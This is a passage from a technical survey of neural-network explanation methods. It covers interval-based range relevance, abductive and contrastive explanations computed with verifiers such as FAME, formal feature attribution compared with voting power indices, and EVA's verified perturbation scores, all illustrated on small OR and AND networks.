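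Complementary features can also receive a relevance of 0 when the scores are meant to show how to reach a different class. At the input (0.3, 0.2, 0.4), the AND score is 0.2 and the prediction is class 0. Changing $x_1$ alone can't raise the score above 0.2, and changing $x_2$ alone can't raise it above 0.3. The second zero-length rule therefore gives both features a relevance of 0 for class 1, although the prediction becomes class 1 only if both rise to at least 0.5.

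### The assumed range changes the score

Range relevance divides by the length of the feature's range, so the score depends on the choice of range even when the network, the input and the prediction stay the same. In the AND network, extending the range of $x_1$ from [0, 1] to [0, 10] makes the active set [0.5, 10], which is 95% of the range, and the score falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Extending it to [−9, 1] instead leaves the active set at [0.5, 1], which is now 5% of the range, and the score rises to 0.95.

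Adam and Likas use ranges that enclose the data. This is harmless for pixels, since brightness has natural limits, but one extreme value of a feature such as income can stretch the range and change the score for every other input. Feature rankings can also change, because each feature has its own range. A long range also includes many off-distribution inputs, which affect the score as much as ordinary ones.

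With a fixed output interval, the score also does not depend on the feature's actual value, because the sweep replaces it. In the AND network, $x_1$ scores 0.5 whether its actual value is 0.9 or 0.51, although it can fall by 0.4 in the first case and only 0.01 in the second before the class could change.

*A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025) avoids both problems by using a feature's boundary value, the smallest change in that feature alone that changes the outcome. At the original input to the AND network, the boundary value is a drop of just over 0.4 for $x_1$ and just over 0.3 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ is closer to the threshold. These values stay the same if the range expands to [0, 10] or [−9, 1]. However, each is in its feature's own units, so comparing age in years with income in dollars requires a common scale. In the OR network, neither feature has a boundary value within [0,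 1], so this measure also fails to detect redundancy.

### The output interval changes the score

The choice of O affects the scores just as much. The table compares three reasonable choices for the same two predictions.

| Output interval | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| the current score or more | (0.9, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0.8, 0) |
| within 0.05 of the current score | (0.9, 0.05, 0) | (0.75, 0.9, 0) |

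The first choice measures what keeps the label the same. The second, which Adam and Likas used for MNIST, measures what keeps the score from falling, and it gives the two features of the OR network different relevance scores. The third also counts a rise in the score as a change. Only the third gives $x_2$ any relevance in the OR network, because raising $x_2$ above 0.95 takes the output out of the interval.

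Adam and Likas repeated the Iris experiment with a radius of 0.0001 around the target output instead of 0.2. The active ranges shrank, in some cases to thin undefined lines, and relevance rose. As the interval narrows around the current output, R approaches the fraction of the feature's range where the output differs at all from its current value. A feature that changes the output by 0.001 over its whole range then scores as high as one that changes it by 0.5. Adam and Likas leave the radius to the user. For explaining a class label, an interval that begins where the label changes is the natural choice, because its meaning doesn't depend on a free parameter.

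### The jump between 1 and 0

The two rules for zero length give opposite scores to nearly identical situations. Suppose a network with the output $c\,x_1$ puts an input in class 0, and we want to know which values of $x_1$ would give an output of 0.5 or more. If c is 0.51, the active set is about [0.98, 1] and R is 0.98. If c is 0.5, only $x_1 = 1$ works, an undefined box remains, and R is 1, the highest possible score. If c is 0.499, no value works and R is 0, the lowest possible score.

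The tolerance can cause the same jump without any change to the network. Suppose a user wants to know which values of $x_1$ would raise the AND score from 0.8 to at least 0.81. No value would, because $x_2$ is 0.8. For a box of width w just above 0.8, interval arithmetic gives output bounds of 0.8 − w to 0.8 + w. With a tolerance of 0.02, SIVIA stops at boxes about 0.016 wide. Their upper bound is about 0.816, so they stay undefined and R = 1. With a tolerance of 0.001, SIVIA continues to a width of about 0.008, rules out every box, and gives R = 0. The boxes in the first run stay undefined because the interval bounds are loose, whereas the rule for R = 1 assumes that undefined boxes come from isolated values that work.

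A reader can't tell from the number alone which rule produced it. Reporting the active and undefined lengths next to R would solve this, as would a separate label for "no value reaches the interval". The sampled necessity score has no such jump, because the fraction of changes that fail is 1 if no value of a feature gives the desired output.

### Measuring how far the score moves

Range relevance records only whether each value keeps the output in O. *Ceteris-paribus Oscillations*, a chapter of an online textbook on explaining models, describes a measure that also uses the size of the change. A ceteris-paribus profile is the curve of the model's output as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. The oscillation is the average distance between this curve and the current output:

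$$\int \big|\, s(x_1,\dots,z,\dots,x_n) - s(x) \,\big|\; g_k(z)\, dz$$

Here z replaces feature k, and $g_k$ weights the feature's possible values. Uniform weights are equal for all values in the range, while empirical weights are proportional to how often each value occurs in the data.

For $x_1$ in the OR network, the curve is 0.8 up to $x_1 = 0.8$ and then rises to 1. With uniform weights, the first part lies 0.1 below the current score of 0.9 and contributes 0.08. The second part contributes 0.01, for a total of 0.09. For $x_2$, the curve differs from 0.9 only when $x_2$ exceeds 0.9, and the total is 0.005. The AND network gives 0.32 for $x_1$ and 0.335 for $x_2$, and $x_3$ gets 0 in both networks. The method therefore distinguishes $x_1$ from $x_2$ in the OR network without requiring a choice of output interval. But both OR scores are small because the features are redundant, as with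 occlusion.

Weighting values by their frequency in the data reduces the influence of the assumed range. In a dataset of 1,000 people, one extreme income has a weight of 1/1,000, however far it stretches the range. The chapter recommends empirical weights when there are enough data, and uniform weights for speed. Its example applies a model of Titanic survival to Henry, a 47-year-old first-class passenger. Under uniform weights, gender has the largest oscillation, at 0.337, followed by the number of siblings and spouses aboard, at 0.169, just ahead of age. The number of siblings and spouses is less important relative to the other features under empirical weights, because most passengers had none aboard and high numbers were rare.

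For the two-input dataset in the first section, empirical weights give (0.05, 0, 0) for OR and (0.35, 0.3, 0) for AND. Prediction difference analysis with marginal replacement gave the same values when measured as plain drops in score. The two methods agree when every replacement moves the score in the same direction. When some replacements raise the score and others lower it, the changes partly cancel in prediction difference analysis, while oscillations add up their sizes.

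An oscillation has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a feature supports the prediction. For Henry, being older would lower the predicted chance of survival and having family aboard would raise it, but both features get positive scores. The chapter therefore recommends showing the profiles alongside the scores. It also warns that the scores don't add up to the prediction, and that the profiles can mislead when features are correlated or interact.

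Range relevance could use the same weights by replacing the length of the active set with the share of data values inside it. This would remove most of the effect of outliers, and the score would still be about the class label.

### Letting the other features vary

Ochnio and de Angelis (2025), in *Subinterval Sensitivity for High Dimensional Models*, also use interval arithmetic, but they leave the other inputs free to take any value in their ranges. They cut the range of one input into N equal pieces, compute the width of the output bounds for each piece, and compare the average of these widths with the width for the uncut range:

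$$S_i = 1 - \frac{\text{average output width over the pieces of input } i}{\text{output width over the full ranges}}$$

The index is 0 if cutting input i doesn't narrow the output at all, and close to 1 if each piece almost fixes the output.

With exact bounds and very fine pieces, the OR and AND networks both get scores of (0.5, 0.5, 0). In the OR network, $x_2$ gets a nonzero score because $x_1$ doesn't stay at its high value. But the scores are the same for every input, so they describe the network as a whole rather than a single prediction.

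Loose bounds also distort the index. Plain interval arithmetic on the OR formula gives (0.75, 0.25, 0), although the network treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ alike. The scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ only because $x_1$ appears twice in the formula. Ochnio and de Angelis argue that trained networks of this type contain no repeated variables and so suit interval arithmetic. This is true of the weights in the network they tested, which had one input and one hidden layer, but not of input features in general, because a feature usually feeds several neurons whose outputs later combine.

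Ochnio and de Angelis scored the 16 weights and biases of that network, which approximated a cubic curve, rather than its input. Their index broadly agreed with Sobol' total indices, a standard variance-based measure, on which parameters mattered most. It took about 300 seconds per run, compared with 600 for the Sobol' indices. They then added a hidden unit that could not affect the output, and all three of its parameters scored exactly 0. A version that estimated the bounds by sampling gave clearly positive scores to parameters with no effect, and they advise against using it for models with more than five inputs.

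With narrower ranges, the index would explain a single prediction. If each feature of the small networks can move by at most 0.1 from its actual value, exact bounds give scores of (0.875, 0.125, 0) for OR and (0.125, 0.875, 0) for AND. In both cases, most of the relevance goes to the feature that currently sets the output, and the rest goes to the feature that could set it after changes within that limit. If the limit is 0.04, the other feature can no longer set the output, and the scores become (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).

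## Feature sets that guarantee a prediction

Range relevance varies one feature at a time, so it misses the redundancy in the OR network. The methods below vary several features at once. They search for a set of features whose actual values guarantee the predicted class, whatever values the other features take within a stated domain. Because the guarantee covers every value in that domain, the other features don't need stand-in values.

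### Two kinds of explanation

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, set out the two definitions on which this work rests. An abductive explanation answers the question "why this class?". It is a set X of features such that

$$\text{every input } z \text{ in the domain with } z_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in X \text{ gets the same class as } x,$$

and dropping any one feature from X breaks the guarantee. A contrastive explanation answers "why not another class?". It is a set Y of features such that some change to those features alone changes the class, while no smaller part of Y is enough.

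Every feature ranges over [0, 1]. At the example input, the OR network has two abductive explanations, {$x_1$} and {$x_2$}, because fixing either feature at its value keeps the maximum above 0.5. Its only contrastive explanation is {$x_1$, $x_2$}, because the class changes only if both features fall. The AND network has one abductive explanation, {$x_1$, $x_2$}, and two contrastive explanations, {$x_1$} and {$x_2$}.

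This symmetry holds for every classifier. If we hold the features in X fixed, only changes to the other features can change the class, so the guarantee fails exactly when some contrastive explanation lies entirely outside X. X therefore guarantees the class if and only if it shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. A set that overlaps every set in a collection is called a hitting set of that collection. The abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa.

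Programs use this duality to list explanations. They pick a smallest set of features that includes at least one from every contrastive explanation found so far, then check whether that set guarantees the class. If it doesn't, they derive a new contrastive explanation from the failed check and repeat the process. The first set that passes is an abductive explanation of the smallest possible size.

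Abductive explanations can include features that a reader would not expect. Izza and colleagues give an example in which a student's final mark is the larger of 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework and the mark for an optional project. A final mark of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project gets 8 from both the weighted sum and the project. The abductive explanation consists of the quiz and the project. It leaves out the perfect exam because the project alone is enough to avoid a lower grade. It includes the mediocre quiz because a better one could have raised the grade to an A, which would also change the class.

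### Finding a set by deletion

The standard algorithm starts by holding every feature at its actual value. It then goes through the features one at a time:

1. Free the next feature, in addition to those already free.
2. Ask a verifier, a program that proves properties of networks, for an input in the resulting domain that gets a different class.
3. If there is such a counterexample, hold the feature again. Otherwise leave it free.

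For the OR network, the algorithm takes the features in order and first frees $x_1$, because $x_2 = 0.8$ keeps the score at 0.8 or more. It keeps $x_2$ fixed because freeing it as well would allow the counterexample (0, 0, 0.4). Freeing $x_3$ changes nothing, so the result is {$x_2$}. If the algorithm had started with $x_2$, the result would have been {$x_1$}. A user who sees only one of these sets could wrongly conclude that the other feature doesn't matter. For the AND network, every order gives {$x_1$, $x_2$}.

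One pass over the features is enough, because freeing more features can only add counterexamples, so a feature that failed the test would fail it again later. The resulting set is minimal, meaning that no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee, but it may not be the smallest such set. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in which {$x_2$, $x_3$} is minimal although {$x_1$} alone also guarantees the prediction.

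The difficult step is the verifier's. For ReLU networks, it can translate the question into a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU with input a and output y becomes

$$a = y - s, \quad y \ge 0, \quad s \ge 0, \quad z \in \{0,1\}, \quad z = 1 \Rightarrow y = 0, \quad z = 0 \Rightarrow s = 0.$$

The variable $z$ records whether the ReLU is off. To test $x_1$ in the AND network, the solver keeps $x_2$ fixed at 0.8 and searches for a value of $x_1$ in [0, 1] that makes $x_1 - y$ less than 0.5. The values $x_1 = 0$, $y = 0$, $s = 0.8$ and $z = 1$ satisfy all the conditions, so $x_1$ must stay in the feature set.

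Each ReLU that could be on or off doubles the number of combinations the solver may have to consider. The general problem is NP-complete (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025, *Explaining, Fast and Slow*), so no known method is fast in every case. The deletion algorithm has to solve it once for every feature.

### Limiting how far features may move

Many methods guarantee the prediction only while each free feature stays within a limited distance of its actual value. This limit changes both the explanation and the computation needed to find it. The table lists every abductive explanation for the two networks, with features still confined to [0, 1].

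| Largest allowed move | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.3 | empty set | empty set |
| more than 0.3, up to 0.4 | empty set | {$x_2$} |
| more than 0.4 | {$x_1$} and {$x_2$} | {$x_1$, $x_2$} |

With a limit of 0.2, neither network's predicted class can change, so the empty set suffices. With a limit of 0.35, only $x_2$ can fall below 0.5, so holding it fixed is enough for the AND network.

An empty explanation means that the prediction is robust within the limit, though the network may still use its inputs. When the limit is small, holding the features in the set fixed guarantees only that small changes to the other features won't change the prediction. Those features may not be enough to recognize the object.

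### Linear bound propagation

A verifier can save time by computing bounds on the output instead of solving the problem exactly. Interval arithmetic, from the previous section, is the simplest method, but it treats two appearances of the same feature as unrelated. Linear bound propagation keeps track of the connection by computing, for each neuron, one linear function of the inputs that is never above the neuron's value and another that is never below it.

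The only difficulty is the bend in the ReLU. If its input a lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

$$\alpha a \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(a) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(a-l)}{u-l}$$

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. CROWN, a widely used version from 2018, can set α to 1 when u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise. It substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until only input features remain, then finds the lowest and highest values over the domain.

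For the OR network with $x_2 = 0.8$ and $x_1$ free in [0, 1], the ReLU's input $0.8 - x_1$ lies in [−0.2, 0.8]. With the lower line, the $x_1$ terms cancel and the output is at least $x_1 + 0.8 - x_1 = 0.8$. With the upper line, the output is at most $0.8 + 0.2x_1$, which is at most 1, and the resulting bounds [0.8, 1] are exact. Interval arithmetic gave [0, 1.8] for the same domain and proved the class only after the domain was split into pieces.

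Linear bounds can still be too loose. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ may each move by 0.2 in the AND network, $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The ReLU's input then lies in [−0.3, 0.4], and the upper line gives

$$\text{output} \;\ge\; x_1 - \tfrac{4}{7}(x_1 - x_2 + 0.3) \;\approx\; 0.43x_1 + 0.57x_2 - 0.17.$$

At the lowest allowed values, 0.7 and 0.6, this is about 0.47. The true minimum is 0.6, so the class can't change, but the bound doesn't prove it. Such a verifier is sound, meaning that everything it certifies is true, but incomplete, meaning that it can't certify some true claims.

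### Freeing many features at once

Testing features one by one is slow for images. If freeing a feature on its own changes the class, that feature belongs to every explanation, so a program can test all features separately and add all such features at once. It can't safely free all the others at once, because features that can be freed separately can't always be freed together. In the OR network, for example, freeing either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone keeps the class, but freeing both can change it.

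Boumazouza and colleagues introduced FAME, a method that uses the linear bounds to certify whole batches of features. Changing each feature can lower a linear bound by a separate amount, and these amounts add up. In the AND example with a limit of 0.2, the lower bound at the input itself is about 0.67, which is 0.17 above 0.5. Lowering $x_1$ by 0.2 reduces the bound by 0.09, and lowering $x_2$ by 0.2 reduces it by 0.11. The bound stays above 0.5 after either change alone, but falls below it after both.

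With several classes, there is one budget for each rival class i. FAME can free a set A of features if

$$\bar b^{\,i}(x) + \sum_{j \in A} c_{ij} \;\le\; 0 \quad \text{for every rival class } i,$$

where $\bar b^{\,i}(x)$ is the bound on the rival's lead over the predicted class at the input, and $c_{ij}$ is the most that feature j can add to that bound. The lead is negative when the rival is behind. Finding the largest such set is a knapsack problem, which is hard with many classes, so FAME takes the cheapest features first. In the example, it frees $x_3$ at no cost and then $x_1$, after which $x_2$ no longer fits. The result is {$x_2$}, although the empty set would do. Boumazouza and colleagues call such a result an abstract minimal explanation, because it is minimal only with respect to what the bounds can prove.

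The bounds become looser as more features change. FAME therefore begins with inputs in which at most m features differ from the original, tries every value of m, and frees the largest batch it can certify. It then recomputes the bounds for that batch plus up to m further features and repeats. When it cannot certify another batch, it tests the remaining features individually, still with linear bounds. An optional final phase passes the result to an exact verifier.

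Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VERIX+, a 2024 method that uses an exact verifier and speeds up deletion by testing blocks of features and halving the blocks that fail. VERIX+ needs an order in which to try the features, while FAME's batches do not. The order affects both the size of the set and the running time, and choosing a good one requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to show.

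The test used two datasets, MNIST digits and GTSRB traffic signs, each with a fully connected and a convolutional network. Pixel values could change by up to 0.05 on MNIST and 0.01 on GTSRB. The table gives the average number of features in a set and the average time per explanation.

| Network | VERIX+ | FAME | FAME with exact final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
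| MNIST, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138 s |

On the convolutional GTSRB network, FAME found smaller sets than VERIX+ in one twenty-fifth of the time. VERIX+'s sets are minimal, but a different choice of features can still give a smaller set. The exact phase removed no more features on this network, so most of its 138 seconds went into confirming that the set FAME had quickly found was already minimal.

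The fully connected GTSRB network is the exception, with 333 features against 313. Boumazouza and colleagues explain that when FAME can't certify a batch, it falls back on a search like VERIX+'s with a weaker verifier, which gives larger sets. This doesn't explain why a single round of batch freeing, without the repeated tightening, left only 243 features on the same network and took about a second. It seems worth running both versions and keeping the smaller set, since both carry the same guarantee.

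### Making the verifier's question easier

In other recent work, Bassan and colleagues keep the deletion algorithm but reduce the computation needed for each check. They build a smaller network by merging neurons that behave alike on the relevant domain. Its outputs are intervals wide enough to contain the original network's outputs, so a feature set that guarantees the class for the smaller network also guarantees it for the original. If the check on the smaller network finds a counterexample, they run that input through the original network. If the class changes there too, the feature being tested stays in the set. If not, the merging caused the failure, so they split some of the merged neurons and repeat the check.

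This procedure ends with the same set as ordinary deletion but takes 41% less time on MNIST, 36% less on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects) and 56% less on GTSRB. Deletion can stop at any point and still return a set that guarantees the prediction, because untested features stay in the set. After 100 seconds per MNIST image, ordinary deletion left an average of 409 pixels in the set, while this procedure left 204.

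*Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) cuts the domain instead of the network. It halves the range of one to three features and runs the verifier on each piece separately. The guarantee holds for the whole domain exactly when it holds for every piece. In the OR network with $x_2 = 0.8$, halving the range of $x_1$ gives one piece where $x_1$ is between 0 and 0.5. The ReLU's input is always positive there, so the ReLU is always on and the program for that piece doesn't need its yes-or-no variable.

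With four hidden layers of 16 neurons, three cuts reduced the total time by 40% on a heart-disease dataset, from 3,318 to 1,974 seconds, and by 37% on the Australian credit dataset. On two other datasets the same cuts made explanation slower, and with two hidden layers they never helped. Queiroz and colleagues link the speedups to the number of variables that disappear. But the heart-disease networks had the largest speedup despite losing under 5% of these variables, so something else must contribute. They chose the features to cut at random, and a better choice might make the speedups more reliable.

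A third approach, from *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), combines the two kinds of verifier. It tries interval arithmetic first and calls the exact solver only when the intervals aren't enough to free a feature. It also uses the intervals to simplify the solver's program. For 180 images of digits and a network with six layers of 12 neurons, this cut the time from 3,505 to 376 seconds. On smaller networks, the extra step often added more time than it saved.

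### From fixed values to intervals

An abductive explanation fixes features at exact values, so it doesn't cover inputs where those values differ even slightly. For example, the explanation {$x_1$} for the OR network covers inputs with $x_1 = 0.9$ but not those with $x_1 = 0.91$. Izza and colleagues proposed inflated explanations, which replace each value with the largest range that keeps the guarantee. For the OR network, the range for $x_1$ is [0.5, 1], and the other features can take any value. For the AND network, the range is [0.5, 1] for both $x_1$ and $x_2$.

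These ranges fix the main weakness of range relevance, which is that it holds $x_2$ at 0.8 while varying $x_1$. They leave $x_2$ free, so the range for $x_1$ in the OR network shows which values of $x_1$ are enough to guarantee the class when no other feature supports it.

Izza and colleagues widen each range in small steps and call the verifier after each one. In the grading example, with steps of 0.2, the rule becomes a quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and a project mark from 7 to 8.8. They tested the method on random forests for 38 datasets, where it took 7 seconds on average. However, small steps need many calls. Widening $x_1$ downwards from 0.9 to 0.5 in steps of 0.01 takes 41 calls. Large steps need fewer calls, but the widening stops too early.

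*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) finds each end of a range with a single optimization. Its first method, Onestep, uses the solver to find the nearest value of the feature at which the class can change, and sets the end of the range just short of that value.

Another problem is that widening one feature's range can leave less room to widen the others. For example, a network might predict class 1 when $x_1 + x_2$ is at least 1. At the input (0.9, 0.8), if Onestep widens $x_1$ first, it gets [0.2, 1]. The range for $x_2$ is then only [0.8, 1], because a lower value combined with $x_1 = 0.2$ would change the class. Their second method, Twostep, first widens each range only part of the way, then widens them all again. If it first goes halfway, the result is [0.375, 1] for $x_1$ and [0.625, 1] for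 $x_2$. These ranges cover 23% of all inputs, compared with 16% for Onestep. In tests on support vector machines and small neural networks, Twostep's explanations covered up to 73% more inputs than Onestep's and took 56% longer to compute.

Widening a range can lower the guaranteed score, because the explanation only has to guarantee the class. Holding $x_1$ at 0.9 in the OR network guarantees a score of at least 0.9, but the range [0.5, 1] guarantees only 0.5, which is exactly at the threshold. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) also raises this objection to ordinary abductive explanations, since the free features can bring the score close to the threshold. Its method frees a feature only if the lowest possible score stays above a level the user chooses. At a level of 0.85, {$x_1$} is the only explanation for the OR network, because {$x_2$} guarantees just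 0.8. In the paper's experiments on boosted trees, this stronger guarantee added only a few features.

### Scores from counting explanations

Formal feature attribution turns these sets back into numbers. The score of feature i is the share of abductive explanations that contain it:

$$\frac{\text{number of abductive explanations containing } i}{\text{number of abductive explanations}}$$

When features can take any value in [0, 1], the scores are (½, ½, 0) for the OR network and (1, 1, 0) for the AND network. A score of 1 means that no guarantee is possible without the feature, and a score of 0 means that the feature is in no explanation. Like the sets, the scores depend on the domain. If features can change by at most 0.35, the AND scores become (0, 1, 0).

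Voting theory has long studied the same kind of count in power indices, which measure how much influence each voter has. If the features are voters, and a set of features wins when fixing their values guarantees the class, then the abductive explanations are the minimal winning coalitions, which lose if any member leaves. The Holler–Packel index counts the minimal winning coalitions that contain a voter and rescales the counts to add up to 1. Formal feature attribution is this index without the rescaling. The Deegan–Packel index gives each minimal winning coalition equal credit, split equally among its members. The Shapley–Shubik index is the Shapley value with v(S) = 1 if S wins and 0 if it loses.

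For example, suppose a network with twelve features computes the score $\max(x_1, \min(x_2, \max(x_3, \dots, x_{12})))$, and every feature equals 0.9 in the input. The abductive explanations are {$x_1$} and the ten pairs that contain $x_2$ and one of the last ten features.

| Measure | OR | AND | Twelve features: $x_1$ | $x_2$ | each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal feature attribution | (½, ½, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
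| Holler–Packel | (½, ½, 0) | (½, ½, 0) | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Deegan–Packel | (½, ½, 0) | (½, ½, 0) | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Shapley–Shubik | (½, ½, 0) | (½, ½, 0) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

Formal feature attribution is the only one of the four that distinguishes the OR network from the AND network. But in the larger network it gives $x_2$ ten times the score of $x_1$, although $x_1$ guarantees the class alone and $x_2$ needs a partner. This happens because $x_2$ has ten interchangeable partners, and each adds another explanation to the count. The share therefore measures how often a feature appears in explanations, not how much it contributes to the guarantee. Shapley–Shubik seems the better choice for measuring that contribution.

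Computing an exact share also requires the full list of explanations, which can be very long. Suppose a network predicts class 1 when at least 10 of 20 on-off features are on. An input with all 20 on has 184,756 abductive explanations. A program can stop early and estimate the share from the explanations it has found, but the estimate then depends on which ones it found first.

### Objections and replies

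Critics of these methods point first to the size of the sets. FAME's explanations for the fully connected MNIST network contain 225 of 784 pixels, even though no pixel may change by more than 0.05. Limiting the domain makes the sets smaller but weakens their guarantee. The guarantee then covers making a pixel outside the set slightly darker or lighter, but not turning it from white to black, so the set shouldn't be read as the part of the picture that makes it a 7.

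The objection is weaker for tabular data. In the random forests that Izza and colleagues tested, the average explanation contained 5.6 of 12 features for census data on income and 2.2 of 4 for irises, with the other features free to take any value. But it contained 36 of 60 features for sonar signals.

Computing time is a more serious obstacle. Even with the improvements of Gomes and colleagues, 20 MNIST images took 2,513 seconds on a network with only eight neurons per layer. The largest network in the work described here is a small residual network for CIFAR-10, on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. In tests by Boumazouza and colleagues, FAME's repeated batch freeing took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor. It freed 476 of 1,024 pixels on average, leaving more than half the image in the explanation, while a single round freed only five or six. These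 methods are therefore practical for small networks but still far from practical for the transformers that gradient methods handle in a few passes.

The guarantee also covers inputs that can't occur, so an impossible counterexample, such as a ten-year-old licence holder, can keep a feature in the set. Adding constraints between features solves this by making the verifier check only possible combinations. Izza and colleagues mention work by Gorji and Rubin along these lines. Excluding strictly impossible combinations seems harmless and can only make a guarantee easier to obtain.

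Constraints based on correlations in the data are riskier. Suppose the domain contains only the two inputs from the first section, (0.9, 0.8, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.6). The value of any one feature then identifies the input, so {$x_1$}, {$x_2$} and {$x_3$} are all abductive explanations for both networks. Formal feature attribution gives each feature a score of 1/3, even though neither network uses $x_3$. Conditional averaging has the same defect for the same reason.

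Probabilistic explanations address all three objections by weakening the guarantee. The class must stay the same with at least a given probability when the chosen features are held fixed and the others are drawn at random. If features are uniform on [0, 1], the OR network predicts class 1 with probability 0.75 when nothing is held, so a user who accepts 0.7 needs no features. For the AND network, that probability is 0.25 with nothing held, 0.5 with either $x_1$ or $x_2$ held, and 1 with both, so the same user still needs both. Sets can become much smaller in large networks, because a rare counterexample no longer forces a feature to stay in the set.

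However, the probability depends on the distribution of the free features, so choosing that distribution raises the same problem as choosing a baseline. Holding more features fixed can also lower the probability. At the input (0.9, 0.2, 0.4), the OR network still predicts class 1, but holding $x_2$ at 0.2 reduces the probability from 0.75 to 0.5. A feature that fails the deletion test may therefore pass it later, so testing each feature once no longer ensures a minimal set.

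Sampling methods estimate such probabilities quickly but give no proof. Bassan and colleagues used a verifier to check sets from two of them, Anchors and SIS. They found that 25% of Anchors' sets guaranteed the class on MNIST, 17% on GTSRB and 3% on CIFAR-10. SIS did worse on all three. Anchors took about a second or less per image, while the verified sets took from two minutes to nearly three hours. A set fails this check if it has a single counterexample, even if it preserves the class for 99.9% of inputs. The low percentages mean that sampled sets can't be treated as guarantees, but they may still be good approximations where a user can tolerate rare exceptions.

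## Guaranteed bounds on the scores themselves

The word "interval" has several meanings in this field. It can mean the range of feature values that leaves a prediction unchanged, such as [0.5, 1] for $x_1$ in the AND network. It can mean limits on the output over a box of inputs, such as [0.8, 1] for the OR network when $x_2$ is 0.8 and $x_1$ is free. It can mean limits on a relevance score, such as [0.1, 0.9] for a Shapley value. The two main methods below, EVA and Verified SHAP, both compute scores from output limits, but only Verified SHAP also guarantees limits on the scores.

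### EVA

Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, introduced EVA, which scores a region of an image by its effect on a worst case. Let the features move anywhere within a box B around the input. The adversarial overlap is the largest lead that any rival class c′ can gain over the predicted class c:

$$AO(B) = \max_{z \in B,\; c' \neq c} \big(s_{c'}(z) - s_c(z)\big)$$

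A positive overlap means that some input in the box gets a different class. Trying out altered inputs can miss the worst one, so EVA uses bound propagation to compute an upper limit on the overlap:

$$\overline{AO}(B) = \max_{c' \neq c} \overline{s}_{c'}(B) - \underline{s}_c(B)$$

Here $\overline{s}$ and $\underline{s}$ are guaranteed upper and lower limits on a class score over the box. EVA then holds region u at its actual values and recomputes the limit over the resulting smaller box, $B_u$. The relevance score of u is the drop in the limit, $\overline{AO}(B) - \overline{AO}(B_u)$. The first term is the same for every region, so an image cut into a 12 by 12 grid needs 145 limits, one for $B$ and one for each of the 144 regions.

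To apply EVA to the OR and AND networks, we can give class 0 a constant score of 0.5. The overlap is then 0.5 minus the lowest class 1 score in the box. The table uses exact limits and lets free features take any value in [0, 1].

| Held fixed | OR, lowest score | OR, overlap | AND, lowest score | AND, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
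| $x_2$ | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The EVA scores are therefore (0.9, 0.8, 0) for OR and (0, 0, 0) for AND. Adding each feature alone to an all-zero input gives the same scores. EVA's scores reflect the redundancy in the OR network, which occlusion and range relevance miss, but they don't reflect the AND network's dependence on both features, because the other feature can still fall to 0 when one is held fixed. Fel and colleagues designed EVA to account for interactions, but it does so only for features that can substitute for each other. Treating $x_1$ and $x_2$ as one region would give it a score of 0.8 in the AND network.

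The scores also depend on the size of the box. If features can move by at most 0.4, the scores become (0.4, 0.3, 0) for OR and (0, 0.1, 0) for AND.

EVA also guarantees only its output limits, which cover every input in the box. The score is the difference between two upper limits, and the true drop can be larger or smaller than that. For example, with plain interval arithmetic, the lower limit for the OR network stays at 0 when $x_2$ is fixed at 0.8, as the earlier range of [0, 1.8] shows. The EVA score of $x_2$ then falls from 0.8 to 0, although every limit is correct.

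### How tighter bounds affected EVA

Fel and colleagues tested this effect on MNIST digits by running EVA with several verifiers. They also tried a version that only samples altered images and provides no guarantees. In the table, deletion measures how much class score remains as the highest-scoring regions are removed, so lower is better. Higher is better for insertion, which adds regions back, and for fidelity, which compares relevance scores with the effects of removals.

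| Source of the limits | Average overlap limit | Deletion | Insertion | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 4.58 | 0.148 | 0.588 | 0.222 |
| Linear bounds, forward | 2.66 | 0.150 | 0.580 | 0.209 |
| Linear bounds, backward | 2.36 | 0.115 | 0.607 | 0.274 |
| All three combined | 1.55 | 0.089 | 0.736 | 0.428 |
| Sampling only | no guarantee | 0.101 | 0.621 | 0.378 |

Fel and colleagues conclude that tighter bounds give better explanations. This is broadly right, although forward linear bounds gave slightly worse explanations than interval arithmetic despite being much tighter. Sampling, which gives no guarantee, also did better than each of the three verifiers used alone, so a good estimate can be more useful than guaranteed but loose bounds.

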